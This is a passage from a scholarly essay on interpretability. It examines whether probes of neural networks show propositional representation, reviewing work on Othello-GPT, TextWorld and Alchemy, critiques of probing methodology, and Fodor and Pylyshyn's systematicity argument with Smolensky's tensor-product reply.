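Chalmers's other example of propositional probing is *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), which examines whether language models keep track of the situation a text describes, including changes the text does not mention. For instance, if a chest contains only a key and "you pick up the key", the chest is now empty.

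The researchers used two kinds of text. In Alchemy, the text lists the contents of several beakers and then gives human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix them. In TextWorld, a player explores rooms and handles objects in a computer-generated text game. The researchers trained two language models, BART and T5, further to continue such texts, and then froze them. They probed each model's encoder, which turns the text into vectors that the decoder uses to write the continuation.

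To test *contains(chest, key)* in TextWorld, the method works as follows:

1. The researchers write the proposition as an English sentence, such as "the key is in the chest". They run it through the same encoder and average the resulting vectors to get one vector, e.
2. They find every mention of the chest and the key in the game text, and average the encoder's vectors at those positions to get another vector, m.
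3. The probe computes a score, eᵀWm + b, for each of the labels "true", "false" and "unknown", and chooses the label with the highest score. Each label has its own table of weights W and constant b, which the researchers fit to labelled examples.

For any one proposition, eᵀW is a list of weights, so the result is a linear probe like those described earlier, except that its weights come from the sentence. One round of training therefore provides a probe for every proposition on the list, whereas the Othello researchers trained a separate probe for each square.

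The table gives the percentage of objects (or pairs of objects) for which the probe got every proposition right, and the percentage of texts for which it got the whole situation right.

| | TextWorld, objects | TextWorld, whole situations | Alchemy, beakers | Alchemy, whole situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 96.9 | 53.8 | 75.5 | 14.3 |
| BART | 95.2 | 48.7 | 75.0 | 7.6 |
| Untrained network | 74.5 | 11.3 | 64.9 | 0.4 |
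| Guess that nothing has changed | 74.1 | 9.7 | 62.7 | 0.0 |
| Guess the most common final state | 81.8 | 1.8 | 32.4 | 0.0 |

The scores for whole situations are clearer evidence that the encoder tracks events than the high scores for single objects in TextWorld, because always guessing the most common state gets 81.8% of single objects right. The results for beakers whose contents changed are also clearer evidence, since the probe on BART got about 55% of these right and a guess that nothing had changed would get all of them wrong. Most of this ability came from the models' original training on ordinary text. T5 scored 94.3% on TextWorld objects without further training on the games, while the best network trained only on the games scored 81.2%.

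In Alchemy, the probe reads the vectors at the beaker's initial description, such as "the second beaker has 2 red", even though the instructions come later. This can work because each token's vector in these encoders can reflect later tokens as well as earlier ones. The information was fairly local, since probes that read another beaker's description did barely better than guessing the most common state. In TextWorld, however, T5's score for objects fell only from 94.6% to 93.2% when Li, Nye and Andreas decoded facts about one object from mentions of a different one. The encoder seems to spread information about an object across the text, which makes it harder to argue that a distinct part stands for that object.

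The researchers then edited the encoder's output in a version of Alchemy with computer-written instructions. They took two texts with the same starting contents, one ending with an instruction that empties the first beaker and the other with one that empties the second. They replaced the first text's vectors at the second beaker's description with the corresponding vectors from the other text. If these vectors encode the beakers' current contents, the decoder should now treat both beakers as empty and not write an instruction to pour from either. After the edit, 75.4% of T5's instructions made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

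This is good evidence that the models use information about the beakers stored at those positions. It is weaker evidence about the propositions the probe decodes, because the edit does not use the probe and replaces whole vectors, including whatever else they carry. The researchers did not edit anything in TextWorld, so by Chalmers's own standard there is evidence that the model encodes *contains(chest, key)* but none yet that it uses it.

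The study is early and used small models, BART with 139 million parameters (weights) and T5 with 220 million. Researchers have since probed larger models, including one with 70 billion parameters, for the locations of places and the dates of events. Others have traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku combines separately stored facts to answer a question. Feng and colleagues built probes that decode who lives in which country by finding the names and countries and then matching them. In *Propositional compositionality in neural language models*, Li, Patil and Rawlins (2026) start from the finding that probes can decode truth and examine compositionality.

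### What the word "generalized" secures

Chalmers's conclusion is about "generalized propositional attitudes", which he defines more broadly than ordinary belief and desire. Everyday language need not have words for these attitudes, their contents need not have sentence-like parts, and a system can have them without having a mind. A mouse's internal map of a place counts because the map can be accurate or inaccurate. A thermostat also has such attitudes when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70.

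This widening settles two objections by definition, because it no longer matters whether neural networks are conscious or have minds, or whether the state for e4 has separate parts for the square and the disc. Chalmers says that one can stipulate such a notion, and he recommends it to AI researchers who would rather avoid philosophical debates. He considers it a further question, and partly a verbal one, whether AI systems have genuine beliefs and desires, since several notions could be called "belief".

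Chalmers makes a similar move in his later paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he describes chatbots as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines quasi-belief the way some philosophers define belief, but offers the definition as a stipulation rather than as a theory of what beliefs are.

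If a thermostat qualifies, the bare claim that Othello-GPT has generalized propositional attitudes is not very informative. The more interesting claims are empirical, and the definition doesn't settle them. The network might have had no usable state for e4, or editing that state might have done nothing, as in the smallest networks that Hazineh and colleagues trained.

It also doesn't settle how much we can predict from an attitude. If a person wants a room to be 70 degrees and the boiler breaks, we can expect them to light a fire or put on a jumper. A thermostat in the same room will only keep signalling to the boiler. Much of the safety case for reading an AI system's goals depends on the system being more like the person than the thermostat, and using the word "goal" for both the person's state and the thermostat's is no evidence that it is.

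### Goldstein and Levinstein on language models

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), defend a similar view of large language models without relying on a single theory of content. They ask whether these models have internal states with truth conditions, collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation, and argue that language models meet them all:

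- The states carry information about the world, as Dretske requires. The evidence is the success of probes.
- The states help to cause the system's behaviour, a condition from Jerry Fodor. The evidence comes from edits, including those on Othello-GPT.
- The states figure in something like ordinary reasoning, which Fodor also requires. In one of their examples, researchers trained transformers on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to encode how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far.
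- The relations among the states mirror relations in the world, as on a map. After seeing how numerical colour codes match the names of some colours, such as reds, GPT-3 could match codes to the names of others, such as blues.
- A process of selection produced the states. Training keeps the weights that reduce error, much as natural selection keeps traits that help an organism survive.

This argument's main strength is its breadth, since someone who rejects one theory may still accept another. But the evidence for the different conditions comes from different networks, and some of it, such as the colour experiment, concerns a model's answers rather than its activations. The argument therefore does not identify one state in one language model that meets all five conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein also report less favourable results. For example, a model that has learned that A is B may fail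 to infer that B is A. They accept that the conditions come in degrees and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to some extent.

They are much less confident about belief and desire, because nearly every theory of these states also requires stable dispositions to act. Rewording a prompt slightly can change a model's behaviour considerably, and they call this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour.

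Coding agents strengthen the case for belief and desire, since they break a task into parts, test their work and change their plans when something fails. But their goals come from the user's instructions, and an agent without lasting memory starts every session afresh. Training may also have given them a patchwork of tendencies rather than a coherent set of desires. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open. They think people who define beliefs partly by internal states will find it easier to settle, because researchers can inspect everything inside a language model. Friedman and Duede disagree and consider methods for inspecting models too fragile to settle it.

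### How far probes are from a thought log

Chalmers himself lists several reasons why current probes fall well short of thought logging. Standard methods require training a new probe for each proposition, so they cannot find a thought that nobody anticipated. Li, Nye and Andreas built a probe that avoids this repeated training, but researchers still have to choose which sentences to test.

Other methods are more open-ended. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into a large set of features without using labels, so they can find features that nobody was looking for. Chalmers thinks sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts than propositions, because no set of features could include a separate one for every proposition. Goldstein and Levinstein mention activation oracles, language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary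 language. An oracle can answer questions its makers didn't plan for, but it is a far more powerful decoder than a linear probe, so there is more reason to worry that it computes the answer itself rather than decoding it from the activations.

Researchers also have to know whether each proposition is true before they can label the training examples. A simulator can supply this information for Othello, but no comparable source exists for most of what people discuss with a chatbot. Even in TextWorld, Li, Nye and Andreas had to train another network to estimate which facts the player could know, and used its confidence to decide which facts to label "unknown".

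Most propositional probes also ignore the structure of propositions. Researchers who train a probe for a black disc on e4 must still train another for a black disc on e5, although the two propositions share a concept. Chalmers considers the probes of Feng and colleagues a promising start because they first find the concepts and then combine them.

Attitudes other than belief are harder still to probe for. Researchers can label boards by where the discs are, but to label activations by what a system wants, they need an independent way of knowing what it wants. Probes also read only activations, whereas Chalmers expects a network to store its inactive beliefs in its weights. He is willing to limit the log to active thoughts, partly because a complete log might be infinite, since anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or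 Tuesday, and so on.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises a different problem: there may be no single correct log. On some theories, a system's attitudes are whatever best makes sense of what it does, and several incompatible sets of attitudes might do this equally well. What appears in the log would then depend partly on the interpreter's choices. Evidence from inside a network can rule out some of these sets, as Nanda's work on Othello-GPT did, but it is less clear that it could ever rule out all but one.

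## The view that probes show only decodable information

Chalmers's case for Othello-GPT combines decoding with editing, but many claims about what networks represent rest on decoding alone. Sceptics about probing think decoding alone supports very little. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) states the assumption that sceptics reject. In its strong form, the assumption is that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict the property from the model's activations.

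A sceptic can accept that networks represent things and that a successful probe has found some information, but still question why the probe succeeded. The input may already have contained the information, the researcher's labels may have supplied the proposition, or ordinary associations among words may explain the probe's score.

### Information that the input already contains

Cats and dogs produce different patterns of activity in the retina, so a powerful enough classifier could use those patterns to distinguish them, but nobody thinks the retina recognises cats. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, explain that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", and that it also affects artificial networks. If each layer computes its activations only from the layer before, anything a probe can decode from a late layer is also decodable,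 in principle, from an earlier one.

This follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, apply it to probes. They measure the information that a representation R carries about a property T as

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T, in bits, and H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once R is known. Processing can lose information but can't add any, so the vectors that a network computes from a sentence carry at most as much information about T as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues argue that for BERT, an early language model that produces a vector for each word, the amounts are equal. Different sentences practically never produce exactly the same vectors, so in principle one could recover the sentence from the vectors, along with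 everything that the sentence determines.

In the earlier example of a network that is given two pictures, suppose the four combinations of cat and non-cat are equally likely. Whether the pictures match is then one bit of information, and the two activations together carry all of it. No linear probe can decode the match, but a probe with two hidden units can. Both probes receive the same information and differ only in which functions of it they can compute.

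Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure information should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. They see no difference in terms of information between finding structure in the activations and learning the task. But they also see that this makes probing much less interesting, because a perfect probe would get the same score on any representation that preserves the sentence. Its score would reflect the language rather than the network. Davies and Khakzar describe an extreme case in which engineers freeze an image network and train a language model to write captions from its activations. The language model is technically a probe, but nobody would credit the image network with the ability to write captions.

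The usual reply is to limit what the probe can do and test whether the limit works. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, another early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always have tag 17 and "dog" always tag 3. These tags follow no pattern, so a probe can only predict them by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call predicting the random tags a control task. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

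| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real parts of speech, but it could memorise far more. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units made it much more selective while barely reducing its accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training and was then the most popular way to limit a probe, did not reliably help.

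Selectivity has its own problems. The score on random tags depends on the activations as well as the probe, because some layers make it easier to identify the word. Hewitt and Liang suspect that this is why ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that got 74.5% of random tags right. It would be the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising, since knowing a language involves memorising many words. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid choosing a limit on the probe in advance. They measure how compactly the labels can be encoded using the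 activations, which reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it.

Researchers still use control tasks, and now sometimes design them to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers transplant them. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state is. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

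The data-processing argument is correct, but it concerns only the amount of information. A layer can't contain more information about a property than the input does, but it can make the property easier to extract. Pimentel and colleagues recommend studying this "ease of extraction", although they say that nobody has a good definition of it. In Othello, the moves determine the board, but working out the board from the moves takes many steps. By the seventh layer of Othello-GPT, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the board. The network must have done much of the computation by then, which is a discovery about the network even though the computation adds no information about the board.

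### The same inference in neuroscience

Neuroscientists were training classifiers on brain activity before machine-learning researchers took up probing. They usually treat the ability to decode information from a pattern of neural activity as strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) calls this the "decoder's dictum" and argues that it is false, even for linear classifiers.

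They first reconstruct the reasoning behind it. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, other parts of the brain must be able to decode it. A neuron could plausibly do this by adding up weighted inputs, which is also how a linear classifier works. The classifier can therefore stand in for the brain, and whatever it can decode is in a form the brain can use.

Ritchie and colleagues reject this last step. They call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because they can use any difference between the experimental conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. For example, most cells in the visual area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex (V1). But classifiers trained on brain scans decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. Low scores can also mislead. Recordings from single neurons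 show that some areas of the macaque brain strongly represent whose face the animal is looking at, but classifiers trained on scans of those areas could not decode it.

Part of this argument doesn't apply to artificial networks. A brain scanner measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons, and a classifier may pick up quirks of that measurement. In an artificial network, researchers can record every activation exactly. But a probe can still pick up information that the network doesn't use. Linear probes decoded the board from the smallest networks that Hazineh and colleagues trained, but edits gave no evidence that those networks used it. Ivanova and colleagues also point out that most of the transformations between layers in language models are nonlinear, so a linear probe may be a poor stand-in for the rest of the network.

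Ritchie and colleagues still think decoding is useful in combination with other evidence. They don't think it's enough for a classifier's performance to correlate with a person's behaviour, because a brain area can carry information that only correlates with whatever guides that behaviour. They want evidence that the structure of neural activity predicts behaviour through a plausible psychological model. In some experiments, for instance, people categorised an object faster when its activity pattern lay further from the classifier's boundary, as a standard theory of decision-making predicts. In artificial networks, researchers can edit the activations to test more directly whether information guides behaviour.

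### Labels that the researcher supplies

Sceptics suspect that the proposition exists only in the researcher's description of the probe's output. The probe outputs a number, and the researcher supplies the words "there is a black disc on e4". Those words have a subject, a colour and a location, parts that the labels used to train the probe lack.

*Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* supports this suspicion with a simulation that decodes the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features, although binary and decimal are different ways of representing numbers. For example, a system might have ten units, one for each digit from 0 to 9. A linear probe that adds up the units for 4, 5, 6 and 7 decodes whether the binary numeral has a 1 in the fours place (4 is 100 in binary, 7 is 111 and 8 is 1000). Three more probes decode the other places, so the four probes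 together recover the whole binary numeral even though the system has no binary code.

One could do something similar with propositions about Othello by using the linear probes for "mine" and "theirs" to score each square as 1 for "mine", −1 for "theirs" and 0 for "empty", then adding up the 64 scores. The total should be positive whenever the player to move has more discs than the opponent. A sum of weighted sums is a weighted sum, so this amounts to a linear probe for *the player to move is ahead*. But who is ahead makes no difference to which moves are legal, so computing it would not help a network trained on random games predict moves. The probe would succeed even if nothing in the network added up the discs.

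The reply to the sceptic is that a probe's success depends on the network as well as on the labels researchers choose. Linear probes on Othello-GPT failed with the labels "black" and "white" but succeeded with "mine" and "theirs". This rules out the idea that any labels would have worked, but it doesn't fully answer the sceptic, since a probe for which player is ahead should succeed too.

Researchers can also compare sets of labels by predicting a network's activations from a list of features, the reverse of what an ordinary probe does. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) calls this an encoding probe. In the paper's example, ordinary probes could identify the speaker from a speech model's activations with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3% accuracy, but these scores don't show which of the two shapes the activations more. To find out, the researchers predict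 the activations from all the features together, then leave out one set at a time and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. The same method can test whether a probe for grammatical category is actually detecting which word is present, since many words nearly always belong to one category. In their experiments, grammatical features and word features each contributed something to the prediction that the other did not. The encoding probe still compares only features that the researchers thought of including.

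### Accurate probes that respond to the wrong thing

Even if every label is correct, the probe may partly measure something else. Ayal Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows this with a small example. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be 1 or 0 in the same way for the food. Compare a probe whose score is T with one whose score is T + 0.5N:

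| Review | T | T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|
| Good service, good food | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good service, bad food | 1 | 1 |
| Bad service, good food | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad service, bad food | 0 | 0 |

Both probes rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both get a perfect score on the usual measure of accuracy. But the second probe's output changes when only the food changes.

Klein tested many probes on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using training reviews in which the opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time. He then changed only what a review said about the food and measured how far the "service" score moved. Among probes statistically as accurate as the best one, these edits moved the score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service on Qwen, and by 25% to 63% on Gemma. In another test, probes on Qwen distinguished biographies of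 surgeons from those of nurses almost perfectly, but changing only the person's gender moved the score by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two professions. More accurate probes were not reliably less sensitive to the irrelevant feature.

The sensitivity came mainly from the data used to train the probe. In ordinary product reviews, words such as "I" and "my" are about equally common in positive and negative reviews. When Klein selected training reviews in which the first person was correlated with negative sentiment, the sentiment probes came to rely on the first person. When he selected reviews without this correlation, the systematic effect mostly disappeared, though some of the effect of food on the service score remained. Choosing probes by how well they did on examples that broke the correlation also helped, but slightly reduced accuracy.

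Klein says this work supports a narrower claim than that probes are invalid. The edits changed the text that the models read, so the results concern what a probe's score tracks in the text rather than how the model uses that information. Another limitation is that language models judged whether each edit had changed only the intended feature, and their agreement with each other was poor to moderate. Even so, if a probe's score moves most of the way from "bad service" to "good service" when only the food improves, it is not simply a probe for *the service was good*.

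### Word associations

The best-known probes for facts about the real world come from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They gave Llama-2 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the names of places, historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict the place's latitude and longitude or the relevant date. The probes minimise

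‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where A contains the activations, W the probe's weights and Y the true coordinates or dates. The first term penalises errors, and the second penalises large weights, which helps the probe work on new names. For places around the world, the probes reached an R² of 0.88 to 0.91. R² measures how much of the variation the predictions account for, with 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative values for doing worse than that. Gurnee and Tegmark described what they had found as "the basic ingredients of a world model".

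Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tests a simpler explanation. Places in the same region tend to appear in text near the same words about language, culture and weather, so a system could learn which names appear in similar contexts without having anything like a map. Static word embeddings record such associations. Each word has one fixed vector that summarises the words appearing near it in a large collection of text. The vector for a name or story is the average of its words' vectors, so it ignores word order, and no network processes the name or story. Barenholtz repeated the analyses behind four published findings, using static vectors in place of activations.

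| What the probe predicts | Measure | Static word vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of a place | R² | 0.50–0.59 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Year of a person's death | R² | 0.42–0.57 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Whether a sentence describes pain | AUC | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Which of 12 emotions a character feels | AUC | 0.84–0.88 | no comparable score |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The pain sentences come from a study of 25 models by Tagliabue and colleagues, and the controls include sentences about fear and other unpleasant experiences. The emotion test follows a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues. Their stories were not available, so Barenholtz used ones that another researcher had generated with the same instructions. The instructions forbid naming the emotion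 but not using the vocabulary that goes with it. A desperate character might lose his job and his wife and face arrest, and the words for these events tend to occur near "desperate". Static vectors gave the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

Some of the associations behind the geographical results are easy to recognise. The vectors for eastern place names are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for western place names are closer to those for words such as "ucla" and "anaheim". Together, these words allow a fairly good guess at a place's longitude, although none of them specifies it.

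The language models still did better than the static vectors. For example, they separated pain from intense positive experiences, which the static vectors did only weakly (0.66 to 0.71). For places, Barenholtz finds that most of the advantage comes from assigning each place to the right country. Using the average location of a place's country as the prediction already gives an R² of 0.96 or more. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and 0.06 for GloVe, one of the sets of static vectors. When he left a whole continent out of training, every method predicted its coordinates less accurately than guessing the average would have. One might expect a probe that had found a usable map to do better.

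Some of the advantage also comes from knowing which place a name refers to. Barenholtz therefore tried static vectors for Wikipedia articles, which represent a particular place or person rather than the words in a name. These reached an R² of 0.79 for coordinates, compared with about 0.90 for the Llama-2 model on the same places, and nearly equalled it on year of death (0.80 against 0.82). The static vectors have one advantage in this comparison, because they are matched to the right article in advance, while the model must infer the referent from the name.

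Barenholtz also says that the article vectors match Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, at predicting coordinates. Their R² values do match, but their typical errors are very different. The median error was 1,192 km for Pythia, 2,448 km for the article vectors and 758 km for Llama-2. R² gives great weight to a few very large errors, so two methods can have similar R² values even when one places most items much more accurately. The language models' maps are therefore more precise than the R² comparison suggests, although this doesn't show that they are more than refined associations.

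Barenholtz claims that accurate decoding on new items can't by itself distinguish a representation of the world from word associations. He does not claim that language models lack models of the world. The largest model he probed had 7 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better on the harder tests. His comparisons also do not address evidence from behaviour or editing, including the Othello edits and the experiments in which researchers changed a model's behaviour by adding an emotion direction.

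On the account of representation used here, a state represents something only if it is used as carrying information about it. A defender of probing might argue that static vectors represent geography because they carry information about it, but the vectors don't meet this condition. They are only a table of numbers, and no system was using the table to locate anything. If static vectors can pass a test, passing it isn't enough to establish representation.

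### Floors and ceilings

A comparison with a simple baseline is more informative if one also knows how much room for improvement there was. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg proposes a score that takes both into account:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the best score available from a stated set of simple features of the input, and the ceiling is the best score available from the whole input. U is the share of the range between them that the probe covers. It is 0 if the probe equals the floor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it scores below the floor.

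For Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Garg's strictest floor uses features that record who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, without computing any flips. After the opening C5, C4 and D3, for example, ignoring flips gives the correct state of every square except D5, which started white and is now black. Far more discs have flipped later in the game, and the floor over whole games is about 0.80.

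| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

In the first row, U is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. The score of 0.74 is higher than the 0.46 that one gets by always giving the most common answer, but lower than the 0.80 that one can get without knowing that discs flip. In the second row, (0.99 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) gives about 0.95, so the probe achieves nearly all of the accuracy that depends on flips. The published value is 0.92 because Garg calculated it before rounding.

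The floor in the table comes from a nonlinear method, so comparing a linear probe with it might seem unfair. Garg therefore also ran a fully linear test of whether adding the activations to the simple features improved predictions. Adding them changed accuracy by −0.001 with the labels "black" and "white", and raised it by 0.18 with "mine" and "theirs".

The nonlinear probes for black and white covered only 45% of the range, but this probably understates what such probes can do. Garg trained them on about 4,700 positions per square, and they were 89% accurate. The original nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues were 98.3% accurate, which would give a U of about 0.9 against the same floor.

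Garg's floor for the place names is based only on their spelling, measured as counts of two-, three- and four-character sequences. The ceiling is unknown, so he sets it to 1, which can only make a positive U smaller.

| Places | Floor (R²) | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B | U (7B) | U (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
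| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |

Spelling alone predicts location surprisingly well, but the probes for the world and the United States do much better. The New York City result is not clearly better than spelling alone. Many of the names there contain a borough or a number, and the largest model's score lies within the margin of error of the spelling-only score (0.29 to 0.37). Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model did best on New York and suggested that larger models might form models of individual cities, but larger models might equally be better at using clues in the names.

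Garg found an even clearer failure in a study by Chen and colleagues, whose probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier given only the wording of the conversations scored 92% to 98%. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had written these conversations by playing users with particular attributes, which made the labels easy to infer from the wording. The probes' scores therefore can't show whether Llama-2-Chat has a representation of its user.

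U depends heavily on the choice of floor. For world places, replacing the spelling floor with Barenholtz's article vectors lowers U for the smaller Llama-2 model from 0.70 to about 0.5, on a slightly different set of places. Neither figure is the correct one, because the first measures what the model adds to the spelling of a name, while the second measures what it adds to the associations of a place that someone has already identified. The choice is easier for Othello because the rules separate placing a disc from flipping one, but even there, a floor that included guesses at flips based on rough rules of thumb would be higher.

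A high U is good evidence that a network's activations contain information beyond the chosen features of its input. In a language model, the extra information may have been stored during training, such as where Lagos is. Othello-GPT can't have memorised most of the boards it was tested on, so the best explanation of its result is that it computes the flips. This finding is more substantial than the sceptic's claim that probes show "only" decodable information suggests.

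But U would be just as high if the network never used the result. Hazineh and colleagues' smallest networks probably didn't use it, yet linear probes read their boards with about 91% accuracy, well above Garg's floor of 0.81. U also doesn't depend on whether the directions for e4 and e5 share a part for "mine", because each square's probe gets its own score. And a probe for the cat's location in a character's dream could score above every floor without the model believing that the cat is there.

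## The view that networks represent facts without sentence-like structure

One can reject the sceptic's view without concluding that a network contains anything like sentences. Perhaps Othello-GPT represents facts about the board in a state that is true or false of the game, but no part of that state stands for "mine", and no part stands for e4 and recurs when the network represents other facts. On this alternative view, networks have states with propositional content but without propositional structure.

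Philosophers were debating representation without sentence-like structure decades before anyone probed a transformer. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. They accepted that networks represent things, but argued that these representations had no parts, and that a mind made of them would lack something that human minds, and probably animal minds, have.

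### Why thoughts seem to need parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn think that thought is systematic, by which they mean that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They compare this to knowing a native language. A tourist with a phrase book can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without having any idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but nobody knows their native language in this way.

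They explain it by shared parts. If the thought that John loves Mary contains representations of John, loving and Mary, then anyone who can form it already has everything needed to think that Mary loves John. If each thought were a single indivisible state, it would be a coincidence that people who can have one can also have the other. They admit that whether the same holds for animals is an empirical question, but they expect that few animals can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but not the one with the triangle larger than the square.

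Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system "classical" if its complex representations contain simpler ones, whose meanings and arrangement determine the meaning of the whole, and if its processes respond to that arrangement. Such a system of representations is also called a language of thought. For example, a classical machine and a network could both infer A from A-and-B, but in different ways. The classical machine writes P whenever an expression of the form P-and-Q appears on its tape. The network has a node that a researcher has labelled "A-and-B", which activates another node labelled "A". Although the first label contains an "A", the first node does not contain the second, and erasing the labels would not change how the network runs. The network could also infer A from A-and-B but not from A-and-B-and-C, because the longer conjunction has its own node, which needs its own connection to the "A"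 node.

A probe's labels are like the labels on these nodes, so the state that a probe labels "there is a black disc on e4" need not have parts that correspond to the parts of that sentence.

A set of active features can leave unclear which features belong to the same fact. A network could represent that John loves Mary with three features: John-as-agent, loving and Mary-as-patient. It could represent that Bill hates Sally with three more. If it represented both facts at once, the same six features would be active as if John loved Sally and Bill hated Mary. More specific features, such as being the agent of a loving of Mary, would separate the two cases, but Fodor and Pylyshyn calculate that a network would then need roughly as many features as a language has sentences.

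That objection depends on how much a network has to represent. Othello has 64 squares with three possible states each, so 192 unstructured features are enough to represent every possible board. A network could therefore predict legal moves perfectly even if its representations of e4 and e5 had no part in common.

Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that connectionists face a dilemma. If a network's representations have no constituents, it leaves systematicity unexplained. If they do have constituents, and the network's processes respond to them, then the network is a classical system running on neural hardware and offers psychologists no new theory of how thought is organised.

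Some critics replied that thought isn't systematic, and others that they did not understand the claim. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin 2009) defends the claim against both. Researchers now test experimentally whether networks *behave* systematically, and Millière and Buckner describe the results as mixed. Standard transformers did almost perfectly on artificial tests that put known words into familiar sentence patterns, but failed almost completely when the patterns were new, such as longer chains of prepositional phrases. Later work attributed much of this failure to quirks in the tests. In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented tasks, after which it followed new instructions as accurately as people do and made similar mistakes. Critics then found trivial variations on which it failed. Even perfect behaviour would not resolve the dilemma, because a network could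 behave systematically by being classical inside.

### Tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, answered by giving networks a new kind of constituent. He describes a structure as a set of roles, each with something that fills it. Every filler f and every role r is a vector, and the state for the whole structure is

s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

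where f ⊗ r, the tensor product, lists every product of an entry of f with an entry of r.

For a two-dimensional example, let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of beloved (1, −1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example leaves it out. John ⊗ lover is then (1×1, 1×1, 2×1, 2×1), or (1, 1, 2, 2).

| Sentence | Filler ⊗ lover | Filler ⊗ beloved | State (the sum) |
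|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (3, −3, 1, −1) | (4, −2, 3, 1) |
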